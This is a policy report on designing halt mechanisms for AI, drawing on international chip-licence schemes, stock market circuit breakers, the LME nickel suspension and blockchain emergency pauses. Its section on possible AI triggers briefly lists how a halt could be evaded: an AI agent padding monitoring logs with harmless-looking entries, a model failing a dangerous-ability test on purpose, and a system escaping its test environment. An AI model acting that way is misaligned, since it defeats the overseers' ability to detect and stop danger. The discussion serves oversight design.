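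A narrower veto would cover only training runs that go beyond anything done before. Existing services would keep running, so one bloc could not threaten to cut off the AI services that another's hospitals use. Such a veto is harder to build because the chips would have to detect those runs.

### What the key holders could never take away

Being outvoted would be less dangerous if chips were guaranteed some basic uses, such as running approved models or working in small groups. Petrie and colleagues imagine that most chips serving ordinary users could work under these guarantees without a licence, and only owners who wanted to develop models would apply for one. Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept this as compensation for being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

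The guarantee for small groups is safe only if the groups cannot combine. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that sites with about 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large training run. They suggest limiting the connections between groups. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another, with an outside connection fast enough for text answers but too slow for training.

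That limit may not last. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites 2025 DeepMind research that achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the bandwidth that large-scale training had previously required. As training methods improved, the rule-makers would have to shrink the guaranteed group, and their power to do so would make the guarantee much less protective.

The effect of irrevocably approving particular models also depends on who grants the approval. Petrie and colleagues point out that if each state can approve its own models, it can exempt itself from the shared rules. If every state must agree, a state can withhold approval from a rival's model even when the model is harmless.

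David Dalrymple, the researcher known as Davidad, devised flexHEG. In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad proposes that chips restrict work only under publicly disclosed policies, so that governments would have no secret way to shut down one owner. Some test data could stay confidential. Disclosure would expose a rule aimed at one country, but it would not stop a coalition from passing it.

Davidad also wants approvers to be able to permanently rule out some future policies. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible in early versions. Someone would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a chip to check, and nobody could later correct the firmware containing those definitions. The states that write the rules might also refuse to limit their own future choices.

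A ratchet, which only lets rules become more permissive, is easier to build. Owners could decline any update that did not benefit them. But governments could then never add a restriction in response to a new danger, so the first rules would have to be very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine introducing a ratchet after a major incident, starting with a ban on all large computations and adding exceptions over time.

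### Ten-minute updates and slow governments

Davidad proposes that policies could change about every ten minutes, so that chips could help in an AI emergency. Governments could broadcast signed policies, which even a chip with no outgoing connection could receive.

The signatures would take much longer. If four approvers each take an hour on average, as in the earlier example with five holders, collecting all four signatures averages just over two hours. The chance of collecting all four within ten minutes is about one in 1,800. Governments that have to judge disputed evidence about a rival's AI would probably take longer than an hour each.

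Even a signed emergency rule may not take effect quickly. In their companion report on the hardware, Petrie and Aarne note that an owner could decline to install a voluntary update. If rules last three months and expiry dates are evenly spread, an uncooperative owner's chips keep following the old rules for another six weeks on average. To bind such owners within ten minutes, the rules would have to expire every ten minutes. A break in the broadcast of more than ten minutes would then lock the chips or reduce them to their guaranteed uses.

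States could avoid much of the delay by agreeing on emergency rules in advance. They might all sign a temporary limit with a published trigger and let any two of them activate it for a day. A longer halt would need every state's signature. The chips would still have to check often for the activation order, so broken connections would remain a problem.

Davidad also wants "a quorum to change the quorum", so that one country or a small group could start the scheme and admit others later without replacing hardware. But this could also concentrate power. Suppose any three of four states can change the membership. Three could expel the fourth and reduce the threshold to two of three, and two of those could then expel the third. Two states would then control the chips of all four, and every step would have followed the rules the chips enforce. Requiring all members to agree to membership changes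 would prevent this, but it would also let any founder keep newcomers out.

### Verification without an off-switch

States could also limit the chips to proving how they had been used, so that nobody could halt a chip remotely. If one state broke a limit on training, the others would see the evidence and could impose sanctions or abandon the limit themselves. Aarne and Petrie argue that such an agreement would probably be more stable than one that chips enforce. They also consider it harder to abuse, because it gives governments no new means of stopping anyone's computing and because an owner can refuse an illegal demand for evidence.

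Their case for stability depends on how much a state can gain by cheating. When verification exposes a cheating state, its rivals can resume their own work at once. But if a state finds a way around enforced rules, its rivals' chips stay locked, and it can refuse to sign the change that would unlock them.

They model this as a choice between two states. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning an unrestricted race is worth W, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and q is the cheat's chance of winning otherwise, a state does better to keep the agreement when

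W · (1 − d) · q < 1.

With W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, cheating is worthwhile only if q is above 0.74. Suppose verification exposes the cheat early and q is 0.6. Cheating is then worth 0.81, so the agreement holds. If a flaw in enforced rules raises q to 0.8, cheating is worth 1.08 and the agreement fails.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, cheating becomes the better choice once q exceeds 0.56. The model also gives defeat by a rival the same value as catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie concede is unrealistic. If defeat is worth 0.3, the limit for q in the first example falls from 0.74 to 0.68.

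They also overstate one conclusion. They write that cheating is never worthwhile, however likely it is to win, once the chance of catastrophe, d, exceeds 1/W, where W is the value of winning. Their inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/W. If winning is worth 4, the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 75 percent, not 25 percent.

Unlike enforcement, verification leaves every state with a large stock of unrestricted chips, so a broken agreement could turn into a dangerous race almost immediately. If a lead of a few hours were decisive, evidence of cheating would come too late. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie thought it implausible that such a short lead would be decisive, but faster AI progress would make it more plausible. Verification also does little against terrorists who do not fear retaliation. Scher and Thiergart found that most technical verification methods needed years of development,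 although inspectors with access to data centres could often do the same job.

The two approaches can also be combined. If a state claims to have lost some chips, a licence scheme could let it prove that nobody has licensed them, so its rivals would not need to fear that the chips are running in a secret data centre.

Petrie and colleagues describe another compromise, in which an owner locks its own chips to a rule for a fixed period and proves this to others. Rival states could take turns committing a few more of their chips. Foreign governments would hold no key, so they could not threaten to halt the chips, but they also could not stop them if a danger appeared that the rule did not cover.

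### The global pause button and states without a key

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects voluntary measures as too weak for frontier AI. It proposes a pause button in which a central authority would issue operating licences and could refuse to renew them when the danger rose. Experts would regularly revise the limit on training as methods became more efficient. Chip registers, production quotas and export controls would support the licences. The proposal aims to stop large training runs, so it would do much less to stop a dangerous model already in use.

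Under its licensing plan, the authority could be a national regulator or a treaty body, but the plan includes no voting rule. The choice of authority determines whether one government or many can shut down the chips. Aarne and Petrie give much more attention to how whoever holds this power might misuse it.

A global limit also needs a way to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed major arms control and environmental treaties and found none with specific conditions for ending the treaty entirely. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw earlier with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

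Finke assumes that states hold no keys to one another's chips. If they did hold such keys, a departing state's chips would remain restricted by the shared rules after its notice period ended, unless the other states released them. A state that makes its own chips could gradually replace the locked ones, but a state that imports all its chips could not, so the importing state would have more reason to hesitate before joining.

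Access to chips is the most obvious inducement for states to join an international AI regime. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that even states that disliked such a regime would join to keep buying advanced chips. It concedes that critics may see an unfair division between states that are allowed a dangerous capability and states that are not, a common complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies more on pressure. The coalition it proposes would first use export controls against outsiders, then diplomacy and sanctions against anyone caught trying to build superintelligence. These measures may secure obedience, but they also give excluded states a reason to develop their own chips.

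Smaller states might join more willingly if they had a say. Aarne and Petrie suggest that these states act together as one approver. Under the basic scheme, that would give them a veto over new rules, though they would first have to agree on how to use it.

Gomes, an adviser to a regional government in Brazil, proposes that bodies such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations check compliance and settle disputes in their own regions. Development banks could help pay for the first chips. Gomes warns that without such institutions, poorer countries would get a system they "can use but cannot govern".

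Some states may care less about having a vote than about having access that nobody can cut off. Davidad suggests letting them run a shared model on their own chips, under terms that bar them from retraining it and the supplier from withdrawing it. A country that lost access to Anthropic's models overnight in June 2026 would have good reason to want this arrangement, but the supplier could then never halt the model there.

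## Stock market circuit breakers: halts by published rule

Most arrangements for halting AI are new or exist only on paper, but US stock exchanges have had a published rule for halting trading since 1988. The rule, called a circuit breaker, stops trading automatically when prices move by a set amount. Nobody has to decide whether there is an emergency, so nobody can hesitate or ask for something in return for not halting trading. The exchanges adopted their first circuit breaker after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6 percent on 19 October 1987.

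### How the US rule works

The current rule compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, with its previous day's close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) sets out three levels.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
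| 20% | Trading stops until the next day | Trading stops until the next day |

A halt goes through these steps:

1. Before the market opens, a data system that serves all the exchanges works out the three index values that would cause a halt.
2. From 9:30 a.m. the system receives a new index value every second.
3. If the index reaches one of the three values, the system alerts the exchanges, which stop trading in every stock. The options markets stop too.
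4. During a 15-minute halt, traders can enter and cancel many kinds of order.
5. Each stock's main exchange then holds an auction to find a price at which buyers and sellers can trade, and normal trading resumes.

The 7 and 13 percent levels can each trigger a halt only once a day. If the market reopens after the 7 percent halt and keeps falling, it stays open until the fall reaches 13 percent. A stock that has not reopened by 3:50 p.m. does not trade again until the closing auction.

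A separate rule, limit up-limit down, covers individual stocks. It sets a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5 percent either side for large companies and 10 percent for others. Exchanges do not allow trades outside the band. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange pauses trading in it for at least five minutes.

### Choosing the numbers

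The exchanges took decades to settle on these levels. The first rule set two triggers, at drops of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, which amounted to falls of 12 and 19 percent. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points, but not by enough to keep up with prices.

The rule first halted trading on 27 October 1997, after the Dow had fallen only 4.54 percent. Trading resumed half an hour later, and within 24 minutes the Dow had reached the second trigger, which closed the market for the day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) records a consensus that neither fall had justified a halt. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, found that the Dow had fallen as far on 11 earlier days since 1945.

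The exchanges then switched to percentages and chose much higher triggers, starting at 10 percent. In May 2010 the Dow dropped about 9 percent and rebounded within minutes, while some stocks briefly traded at one cent. The rule did not halt trading because the fall was less than 10 percent. The exchanges adopted the present levels as a pilot in 2012, and the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) made them permanent.

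### Four halts in March 2020

Trading halted at the 7 percent level on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, including the one on 16 March, which came after one second. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the rule had worked as intended and had apparently calmed the market. More than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading on time, and every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

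The main futures exchange was slower because its staff halted trading by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts during these delays over the four days. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that arrived too late.

The group consisted of exchanges and a self-regulatory body, with advisers from large trading firms, so its members were partly judging their own rule. Prices became steadier after each halt, but they might have done so without it. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* tries to isolate the halts' effect. It finds that prices swung more and trading became more expensive immediately after reopening, but that the halts encouraged people to buy the stocks that had fallen furthest. It concludes that the halts helped on balance.

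But Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that he saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before the halts and that the market would probably have been fine without them. If he is right, all four halts were wrongful, but investors lost only about 15 minutes of trading each time.

### More than a thousand halts in one morning

The single-stock rule performed much worse on 24 August 2015. Share prices fell sharply at the opening, though by less than the 7 percent needed for a market-wide halt. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, safeguards meant to prevent a crash delayed the start of trading on the New York Stock Exchange for nearly half of the shares that exchange-traded funds held. These funds are baskets of shares that trade like a single stock, and traders could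 not easily tell what a basket was worth when many of its shares had no current price.

Fund prices plunged on August 24, 2015, and the exchanges imposed 1,278 trading halts, most of them on exchange-traded products. The halts affected 327 of these products, according to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. SEC economists Gerig and Murphy attribute the funds' halts to a surge in trading just as the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell pulled back (*The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*).

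The rules for reopening after a halt made the disruption worse. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca rules partly responsible for August ETF rout, SEC says* reports that one exchange allowed each fund to reopen only within a narrow price range. This kept funds that had fallen too far from recovering quickly, and it may have caused further halts. Automatic restarts need to be designed as carefully as automatic halts, and safeguards that work separately can interfere with each other.

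### The magnet effect

Publishing the trigger for a halt lets people act before the halt happens. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model of a market with a circuit breaker to the same market without one. Some investors sell as the trigger approaches, because a halt would leave them stuck with shares while news keeps arriving. The price must fall to attract buyers, which brings the trigger closer and makes others sell. Economists call this the magnet effect.

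Suppose the market is down 6 percent and an investor sees a one-in-four chance that it will fall to 7 percent, which would trigger a halt. If being unable to sell until tomorrow would cost the investor 4 percent of the shares' value, the investor would accept a price up to 1 percent lower to sell now. Enough sales at that price would take the market almost to the trigger. If the halt would last only 15 minutes and cost 0.2 percent, the investor would accept a price only 0.05 percent lower. A short halt should therefore prompt much less selling beforehand than one that closes the market for the day.

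In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. These triggers were too close together. On 4 January the market reached the second within minutes of reopening from the first halt. On 7 January the whole session, including the pause, lasted about half an hour, and regulators then abandoned the rule. US exchanges had also set their triggers too close together in 1997. Wang, Kim and colleagues also judge China's halts a failure in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*.

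The American evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues studied trading in S&P 500 futures, contracts that follow the index, from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a trigger, trading increased, prices swung more and sharp falls became more likely. This supports the model but doesn't prove it, because large falls tend to be turbulent with or without a breaker.

The WFE, an association of stock exchanges, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts of March 2020, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts. The MWCB Working Group reports that the index fell 6.07 percent on 11 March and 12.18 percent on 16 March, and both times rose again before reaching the next trigger. The group draws no conclusion about the 20 percent level, which has the longest halt and where the effect should be strongest.

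Changing what triggers the halt may also help. In *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019) find in a model that a trigger based on volatility weakens the pull of a trigger based on price declines. Chen recommends looking for direct signs that a market has stopped working, such as disorderly trading. Using such signs would prevent some wrongful halts, but someone would have to define them, and a vague definition would return discretion to whoever applies it.

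### Nickel, March 2022

When the price of nickel surged in March 2022, the London Metal Exchange (LME), the main market for industrial metals, had both automatic limits and managers who could halt trading. Several traders, including the Chinese company Tsingshan, had bet that the price would fall. As it rose after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, some of them bought nickel to limit their losses, which drove the price up further. On Monday 7 March it rose 69 percent. Senior managers discussed a suspension but decided that the market was still orderly.

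The exchange's price bands rejected trades outside a set range. At 4:49 the next morning, junior staff in Hong Kong, the only people on duty, switched off the bands because the bands were blocking genuine trades. According to the *Final Notice* (2025) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the exchange had neither trained these staff to recognise that genuine trades could make a market disorderly nor told them to alert a manager. The price rose from $60,000 a tonne to more than $101,000 in 79 minutes.

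Matthew Chamberlain, the exchange's chief executive, happened to wake at about 5:30 and check the market. By 5:50 he had concluded it was disorderly, but trading did not stop until 8:15. At 12:05 the exchange cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight. The trades were worth about $12 billion, according to the High Court's judgment in *Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange* (2023). Elliott, an investment firm, said the cancellation cost it $456 million in profits, and the trading firm Jane Street said it lost $15 million.

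If the trades had stood, the exchange's clearing house, which guarantees each trade, would have demanded $19.75 billion in security from its members that morning. It expected at least five of them to default, and covering their positions would have meant buying still more nickel. This was a serious reason to cancel the trades, but the people who cancelled them also had an interest in the result. The exchange and the clearing house were profit-making companies that shared a Hong Kong owner and several directors, and the clearing house would have had to deal with the defaults.

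Elliott argued that the exchange had used its power for an improper purpose. The High Court rejected the complaint and found that the exchange had acted for the market as a whole, not to favour one group of traders. It also held that Chamberlain did not have to consult the losers or find out why the price had risen. The court accepted Chamberlain's definition of an orderly market as one that a reasonable exchange could adopt, since neither the law nor the exchange's rules defined the term.

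Elliott appealed and lost. The Court of Appeal noted in *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange* (2024) that, by statute, an exchange acting as a regulator owes damages only for bad faith, which Elliott did not allege, or for a breach of human rights. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in January 2025, according to the LME's *Judicial review*. The courts had little to test the exchange's decision against because the trigger was undefined and the situation was urgent.

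Chamberlain also decided when to restart trading. Nickel trading resumed on 16 March, after Tsingshan's banks had arranged to support the company. This made defaults less likely, but everyone else had to wait while one of the companies behind the crisis got help.

The FCA fined the exchange £9.2 million in March 2025 for inadequate controls, not for suspending the market or cancelling trades. Senior managers did not learn that the price bands were off until around 9 March, and the exchange did not tell the regulator for more than two months. Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025) reports that the exchange has since limited daily price moves to 15 percent. According to the exchange, the regulator did not find that the old bands could have prevented the disorder. The bands would at least have slowed the price rise and given managers more time.

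### Discretion with a time limit

US law also lets officials halt trading at their discretion, but for limited periods. Under section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC can suspend trading in one security for up to ten business days if it believes the public interest and the protection of investors require it. It can suspend the whole market for up to 90 calendar days, but only after notifying the president and hearing that the president does not disapprove. Its emergency orders, which can change or suspend market rules, last up to ten business days, and it can extend them to a maximum of 30 calendar days if it finds the emergency continues.

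The SEC once got around the ten-day limit on trading suspensions by issuing one order after another, which kept a Canadian company's shares suspended for more than a year. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could not keep renewing a suspension for the same circumstances. The ruling applied only to the SEC, and in 2010 the Interior Department could still replace its blocked drilling suspension with another that had the same effect.

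Trading does not always resume when a suspension expires. For shares that trade outside the exchanges, brokers generally have to review the company before they can publish prices again, and some never do. Anyone designing a time limit for AI halts would need to check whether customers, cloud providers or insurers could keep a system offline after the order ended.

### Which AI triggers could work?

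An automatic trigger needs a number that somebody can measure continuously and that the people affected cannot easily change. The S&P 500 comes close, because many buyers and sellers with money at stake produce the prices and a separate company calculates the index every second. The MWCB Working Group preferred an index to any single traded product because a few large orders can briefly distort one product's price. For AI systems, the company that a halt would hurt often produces the number.

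| Possible trigger | How someone could avoid a halt | How someone could cause a wrongful halt |
|---|---|---|
| An isolated system connects to the internet | The company classifies the system as not isolated | An intruder opens a connection |
| The monitoring record has a gap | An AI agent fills the record with harmless-looking entries | An attacker blocks the record |
| A filter flags an unusual share of requests as dangerous | The company makes the filter less sensitive | A rival floods the model with dangerous requests |
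| A model passes a test of dangerous abilities | The model fails on purpose, or the company tests it carelessly | An evaluator sets too easy a test |

The first two are the most promising because they record events, and an outside auditor could check the equipment. OpenAI already stops work automatically if a model in training reaches the internet. Tests of dangerous abilities measure the danger more directly, but companies run them only occasionally and experts dispute what the scores mean. No one can yet measure whether an agent is pursuing a harmful goal, so people will still have to judge many of the worst cases.

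A system that is measured continuously also needs a monitor with a very low false alarm rate. If a monitor checks a system every second and each check has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, it will halt the system wrongly about 32 times a year. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce this number, provided the same fault does not cause them all, but it would delay each halt by a few seconds.

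Fixed thresholds can also become outdated, as the Dow's point triggers did. If computing becomes cheaper and training more efficient, systems below the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million limit will become more capable. Updating the limit by a published formula would leave less room for favouritism than having the Secretary of Homeland Security revise it each year, as the bill provides.

Companies might also rush to finish a training run or copy a model elsewhere if a halt was about to be triggered. The magnet effect suggests they would have more reason to do so if they expected a long halt with no clear end. They would have little reason to evade an hour's pause. A wrongful pause that short would also do less damage, although even a short interruption can cause serious problems when an AI agent is halfway through a task.

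Automatic restarts carry over less well to AI. During a stock market halt, traders enter new orders, and the auction uses them to find a better price. An AI system that has broken out of its test environment will be just as dangerous after 15 minutes unless someone has repaired it. A trigger for AI could instead impose a short pause during which a named person must either restart the system or give written reasons for keeping it off. Anyone extending the halt would need new evidence, much as the Supreme Court required of the SEC.

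The nickel case shows how easily staff can override an automatic safeguard. The staff who could switch off the price bands were also taking calls from traders who wanted their orders accepted. Engineers with a deadline at an AI company would be under similar pressure. An override should therefore immediately alert someone outside the team who is on duty.

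## Blockchain guardians who can pause a protocol

A blockchain is a shared record that many independent computers keep. A smart contract is a program on that record that runs as written whenever someone uses it, and a protocol is a set of smart contracts that provides a service such as lending. Stock exchanges have managers who can step in when automatic rules fail, but the designers of many blockchain protocols wanted nobody to be in charge. People who hold a protocol's tokens can usually vote on changes to it, and they form a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. Many DAOs still appoint a guardian, a person or committee that can pause the protocol in an emergency. Committees usually act through a multi-signature account, or multisig, which can act only after k of its n members sign with their own secret keys.

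### Thefts take minutes and votes take weeks

On 18 April 2026, thieves tricked a system that moves KelpDAO's tokens between blockchains into releasing tokens worth about $292 million, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026). The security firm QuillAudits found that within 27 minutes they had gathered about 75,700 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in one account. KelpDAO's emergency committee paused the contracts at 18:21 UTC, 46 minutes after the theft. The pause stopped the thieves from taking about $100 million more when they tried again at 18:26 and 18:28.

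A vote would have been too slow to stop either attempt. Under *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*, a change to the software of Arbitrum, a large blockchain built on top of Ethereum, typically takes at least 42 days from the first poll. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes what can happen when nobody can act sooner. In March 2023, a thief drained $197 million from the lending protocol Euler, and its supporters had to negotiate for the money's return.

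Guardians can't stop every attack. Some begin and end within a single block, the batch of transactions that a blockchain records at one time, so a pause can protect only the money that is left.

### Four ways to limit a guardian

| | Who can pause | Who can restart | Can they move users' funds? | What misuse costs them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound | A multisig that token holders appoint | Token holders; in the current version, the guardian too | No | Token holders can replace them |
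| Maker (disabled in 2025) | Token holders who together destroy enough of their tokens | Nobody, though token holders could launch a new version | No | The tokens, even if the shutdown was justified |
| Arbitrum | Nine of twelve elected council members | The council, though it has left the release of frozen funds to token holders | Yes | Removal, or defeat at the next election |
| Lido | A committee, once per contract | The pause ends by itself, or sooner by vote | No | The power to pause that contract again |

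OpenZeppelin (2019) reviewed the original guardian of Compound, a lending protocol, and found that it could not stop users from withdrawing their deposits or repaying their loans, and could not lift a pause. Compound's *Governance* lists withdrawals among the functions the current guardian can pause, and the guardian can now lift a pause with the same command that imposes it.

In November 2025 Compound paused withdrawals in three markets after a risk adviser warned that money was running short. It reopened two of them the next day, according to The Defiant's *Compound Resumes Withdrawals from USDC, USDS Markets*. Guaranteeing that users can always withdraw protects them from a bad guardian. But when a market can't pay everyone, the users who withdraw first take money from those who stay, so the guarantee can make an emergency worse.

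Maker, now called Sky, issues a token worth about one dollar. Holders of its voting token, MKR, could enable an emergency shutdown without a committee by depositing their tokens in a contract that immediately destroyed them. Once the deposits reached a set amount, anyone could start the shutdown, which was permanent and let users reclaim the assets behind their loans and coins. Sky's *Emergency Shutdown* explains that this was partly a defence against a malicious majority of voters.

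Making holders destroy tokens to trigger a shutdown was meant to prevent frivolous shutdowns, but it discouraged people trying to protect users more than people betting against MKR. Suppose a shutdown would save users $100 million, and one holder's share of that is 2 percent. That holder would lose money by destroying more than $2 million of tokens, even though everyone together would gain far more. Someone who expects to make $50 million from a fall in MKR's price could destroy almost $50 million of tokens and still profit.

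Raising the required amount deters such an attacker but also makes an honest shutdown less likely. Maker's documentation once gave the figure as 50,000 MKR, and by 2025 it was 500,000. MakerDAO's *Emergency Shutdown Module* shows that holders had destroyed 0.001306 MKR in total. Holders who deposited too little also risked losing their tokens without triggering a shutdown, because the majority could disarm the contract before deposits reached the required amount. In May 2025 Sky (2025) put a proposal to token holders that disabled the shutdown by setting the required amount to infinity.

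Any nine of the twelve members of Arbitrum's Security Council, acting together, can install any software on the blockchain without delay. Arbitrum's constitution restricts this to "a true security emergency" and requires a public report afterwards. Token holders elect six members each year. The constitution advises against electing more than three people from one organisation, since four members can block a decision.

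Removing a council member early takes nine council votes, or a token-holder vote with five-sixths support and enough turnout. Elections are therefore the main check on members, but they depend on people being willing to run and vote. Goverland, which hosts DAO votes, lists fatigue among candidates and voters as a reason for the change from two elections a year to one.

Lido, which pools users' ether to earn rewards, places the strictest limits on its guardians. Under the design in its *GateSeal*, a committee could pause certain contracts once, for at most 14 days, and its authority expired within a year even if it never acted. The committee could not take money or extend the pause, so the worst a captured committee could do was block withdrawals for 14 days. In one drill, the members were ready to pause in slightly under 25 minutes, according to *Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and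 Validator Exit Bus Oracle*.

No committee used this power in three years, but every renewal needed a vote. Lido's *CircuitBreaker* describes the permanent replacement that Lido deployed in 2026. A committee still loses its power over a contract by pausing it. Under the initial settings, it must also signal at least once a year that its members can still act, or it loses all its authority. The pause now lasts 21 days, which allows a week to analyse the problem, a five-day vote, a second five-day vote if the first attracts too few voters, and a compulsory four-day delay.

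An attack on the trading protocol Balancer in November 2025 shows the risk of letting the authority to pause expire. Balancer's developers could pause each pool of money only during a fixed period after its launch. Elem and Talmon report that thieves emptied older pools whose period had ended, while the team paused newer ones in time. A halt that ends automatically limits abuse, but the authority to halt should not expire while the system is still in use. Lido's yearly signal is a better solution because it removes a committee that has stopped responding and lets an active one continue.

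### How often pauses come in time

Early guardians were slow to pause protocols under attack. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on blockchain finance up to April 2022, found that 87 of 183 victims had a way to pause. Of these, 51 paused within 48 hours of the attack, but only one within the first hour.

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. An emergency measure could in principle have helped in 601 of them, and someone used one in 130. They verified who acted, how fast and with what result in 52 of those cases.

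| Who acted | Cases | Typical time to contain the attack | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed group of key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38% |
| A council with delegated powers | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54% |
| A vote or similar collective decision | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% |

These figures don't show that slower decisions work better, because the groups faced different tasks. Two of the five collective decisions, for example, recovered money that somebody else had already frozen. The comparison between key holders and councils is more useful. Nine cases are too few to show that councils do better, but they suggest that consulting more people takes perhaps half an hour to an hour longer.

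The 30-minute figure also makes guardians look more effective than they are, because it is measured from the first credible alert rather than from the theft. When thieves stole $625 million from the Ronin network in March 2022, nobody noticed for six days, a delay that better monitoring would have shortened but a faster committee would not.

A quick freeze can also fail to hold stolen money. During the Balancer attack, the developers of another blockchain, Sonic, froze the suspected thief's accounts within two hours. The freeze blocked direct transfers, but the thief used another way to authorise payments from those accounts and moved 78.5 percent of the money out.

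Neither study shows how often attackers capture the guardians' own keys, but it does happen. In October 2024, thieves stole about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a lending protocol, after compromising the devices that some of its authorised signers used to approve transactions. Radiant's council took almost two hours to pause the protocol on every affected blockchain, and the compromised signers kept their places for another four and a half hours. The loss was so large because the signers' keys could do more than pause the protocol, whereas a thief with the keys of a Lido committee could only block withdrawals for a while.

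### From pausing to taking

The largest interventions stopped whole blockchains or took control of particular accounts. In October 2022, after a $570 million theft, the operators of the BNB Chain agreed to stop recording transactions. This limited the loss, but it also prevented everyone else on the network from making transactions.

Operators of the Sui blockchain were more selective in May 2025, when thieves took $220 million from Cetus, a trading protocol. They quickly froze $162 million by refusing to process transactions from two of the thieves' accounts. Returning the money required new software that could move it without the thieves' keys. A wider group, made up of the operators and their backers, voted on whether to do this, with votes in proportion to the tokens they had committed to the network. The Sui Foundation abstained, and 90.9 percent voted yes.

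The KelpDAO theft led to emergency measures in several places, including Aave, a large lending protocol where the thieves had used their tokens as security to borrow ether. Aave's guardian froze lending in a form of ether on five blockchains, though the thieves had borrowed on only two. BlockSec's *The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026) argues that the freeze was the only way to limit the damage. It also estimates that the affected markets held more than $6.7 billion, and most of their users had never dealt with KelpDAO. Four days after the theft, five of the six affected markets were still frozen.

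On 21 April, about 58 hours after the theft, Arbitrum's council took 30,766 ETH, worth about $71 million, from one of the thieves' accounts. The council did not have the account's key, so it temporarily replaced a contract that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum, sent a transfer order that appeared to come from the thieves, and then restored the original. The money went to an address that only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can unlock. Less than five hours later, the thieves began scattering about 50,000 ETH they held on Ethereum, where the council has no such power. They may have planned this anyway, but a partial freeze can also alert thieves to move whatever is not yet frozen.

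On 2 October, the council also preventively blocked the activation of new contracts of one type because it feared attacks that use AI, but it left existing ones running (채, 2026, *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동*).

On 29 October thieves stole about $6.4 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The next day the council used another forced transfer to take 8,425 ETH and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens from one of the thieves' accounts, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). The seized funds were worth roughly $30 million. The council needed about a day to act, compared with more than two the previous time.

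That was about 1 percent of the money frozen after the Binance theft. Tether and Circle, two companies that issue tokens worth a dollar each, froze nearly all the rest. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) reports that they began blocking accounts within an hour. Neither company needs a council or a vote to freeze funds, so the fastest and largest freezes came from those with the fewest checks on their authority.

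### Can a power to freeze thieves stay limited to thieves?

Critics object that the method Arbitrum used on thieves would work on anyone. BlockSec supports the April transfer but concedes that the council's power is "constrained by governance norms, not by code". Several people who replied to the council's report, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), thanked the council but asked it to publish when it would use the power, who could request it and what would prevent abuse. *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) raised the question of control again after the October transfer.

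Governments and courts have noticed such powers too. The council acted in April with information from law enforcement about the thieves' identity. On 1 May a US court order barred Arbitrum DAO from moving the ether, because people with old court judgments against North Korea, the suspected sponsor of the theft, wanted it as compensation. A week later token holders voted, with 91 percent in favor, to send the money to a relief fund for the victims, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). The order could still block the transfer.

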